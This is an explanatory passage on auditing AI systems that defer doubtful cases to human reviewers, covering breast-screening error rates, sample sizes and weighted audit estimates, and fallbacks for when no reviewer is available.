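Reviewers of deferred cases never see the system's confident mistakes. In the Norwegian comparison, only about 45% of interval cancers received the top score, with either version of the software. The other 55% followed scans that would have had a single reader in MASAI and might have had none in a more automated programme. Some of those tumours were probably not visible at the time, but nobody can tell how many without checking the scans.

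The usual remedy is to send a random sample of undeferred cases to a person who does not know what the system decided. The rarer the errors, the larger the sample must be. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Screening programmes therefore also need cancer registries, which reveal misses without anyone rereading a scan. For loans, essays or software repairs, where errors are more common, a few hundred audited cases can be informative.

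An audit can check a larger share of cases near the threshold as long as it also samples the rest. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, 900 with high confidence and 100 just above its threshold. Auditors check 45 of the 900 and find 1 error, then check 50 of the 100 and find 5. Each error in the first group represents 20 and each in the second represents 2, so the estimate is 20 + 10, or 30 errors in 1,000 cases. Applying the raw rate of 6 errors in 95 checks to all 1,000 cases would give about 63, roughly twice as many. The high-confidence group accounts for 20 of the 30 estimated errors, which an audit of borderline cases alone would have missed. But the estimate of 20 is based on a single error, so the auditors should check more high-confidence cases before relying on it.

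### When no reviewer is available

In MASAI, the software could not process 342 scans, and these went to ordinary double reading. This fallback works only while a programme still has enough radiologists to do it, so a clinic that relies on AI to replace half its readings also needs a plan for when the software is down.

A missing reviewer is a harder problem, because the system has already found the case too doubtful to decide. The deferral formula should include the harm from waiting in d, the penalty for a review. A screening scan can usually wait a few days, so d hardly changes. Possible sepsis cannot wait, and the right fallback may be to alert another doctor or to begin a treatment that does little harm if the patient turns out to be well. An agent that gets no answer can continue with steps that are easy to undo, save its work and leave the irreversible step for later.

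The worst fallback is to let the system's guess stand once a time limit passes. The cases it was least sure of would become automated decisions whenever the reviewers were busiest, and the records would still list them as deferred. Under Article 22, they could also count as solely automated decisions, because no person had considered them.
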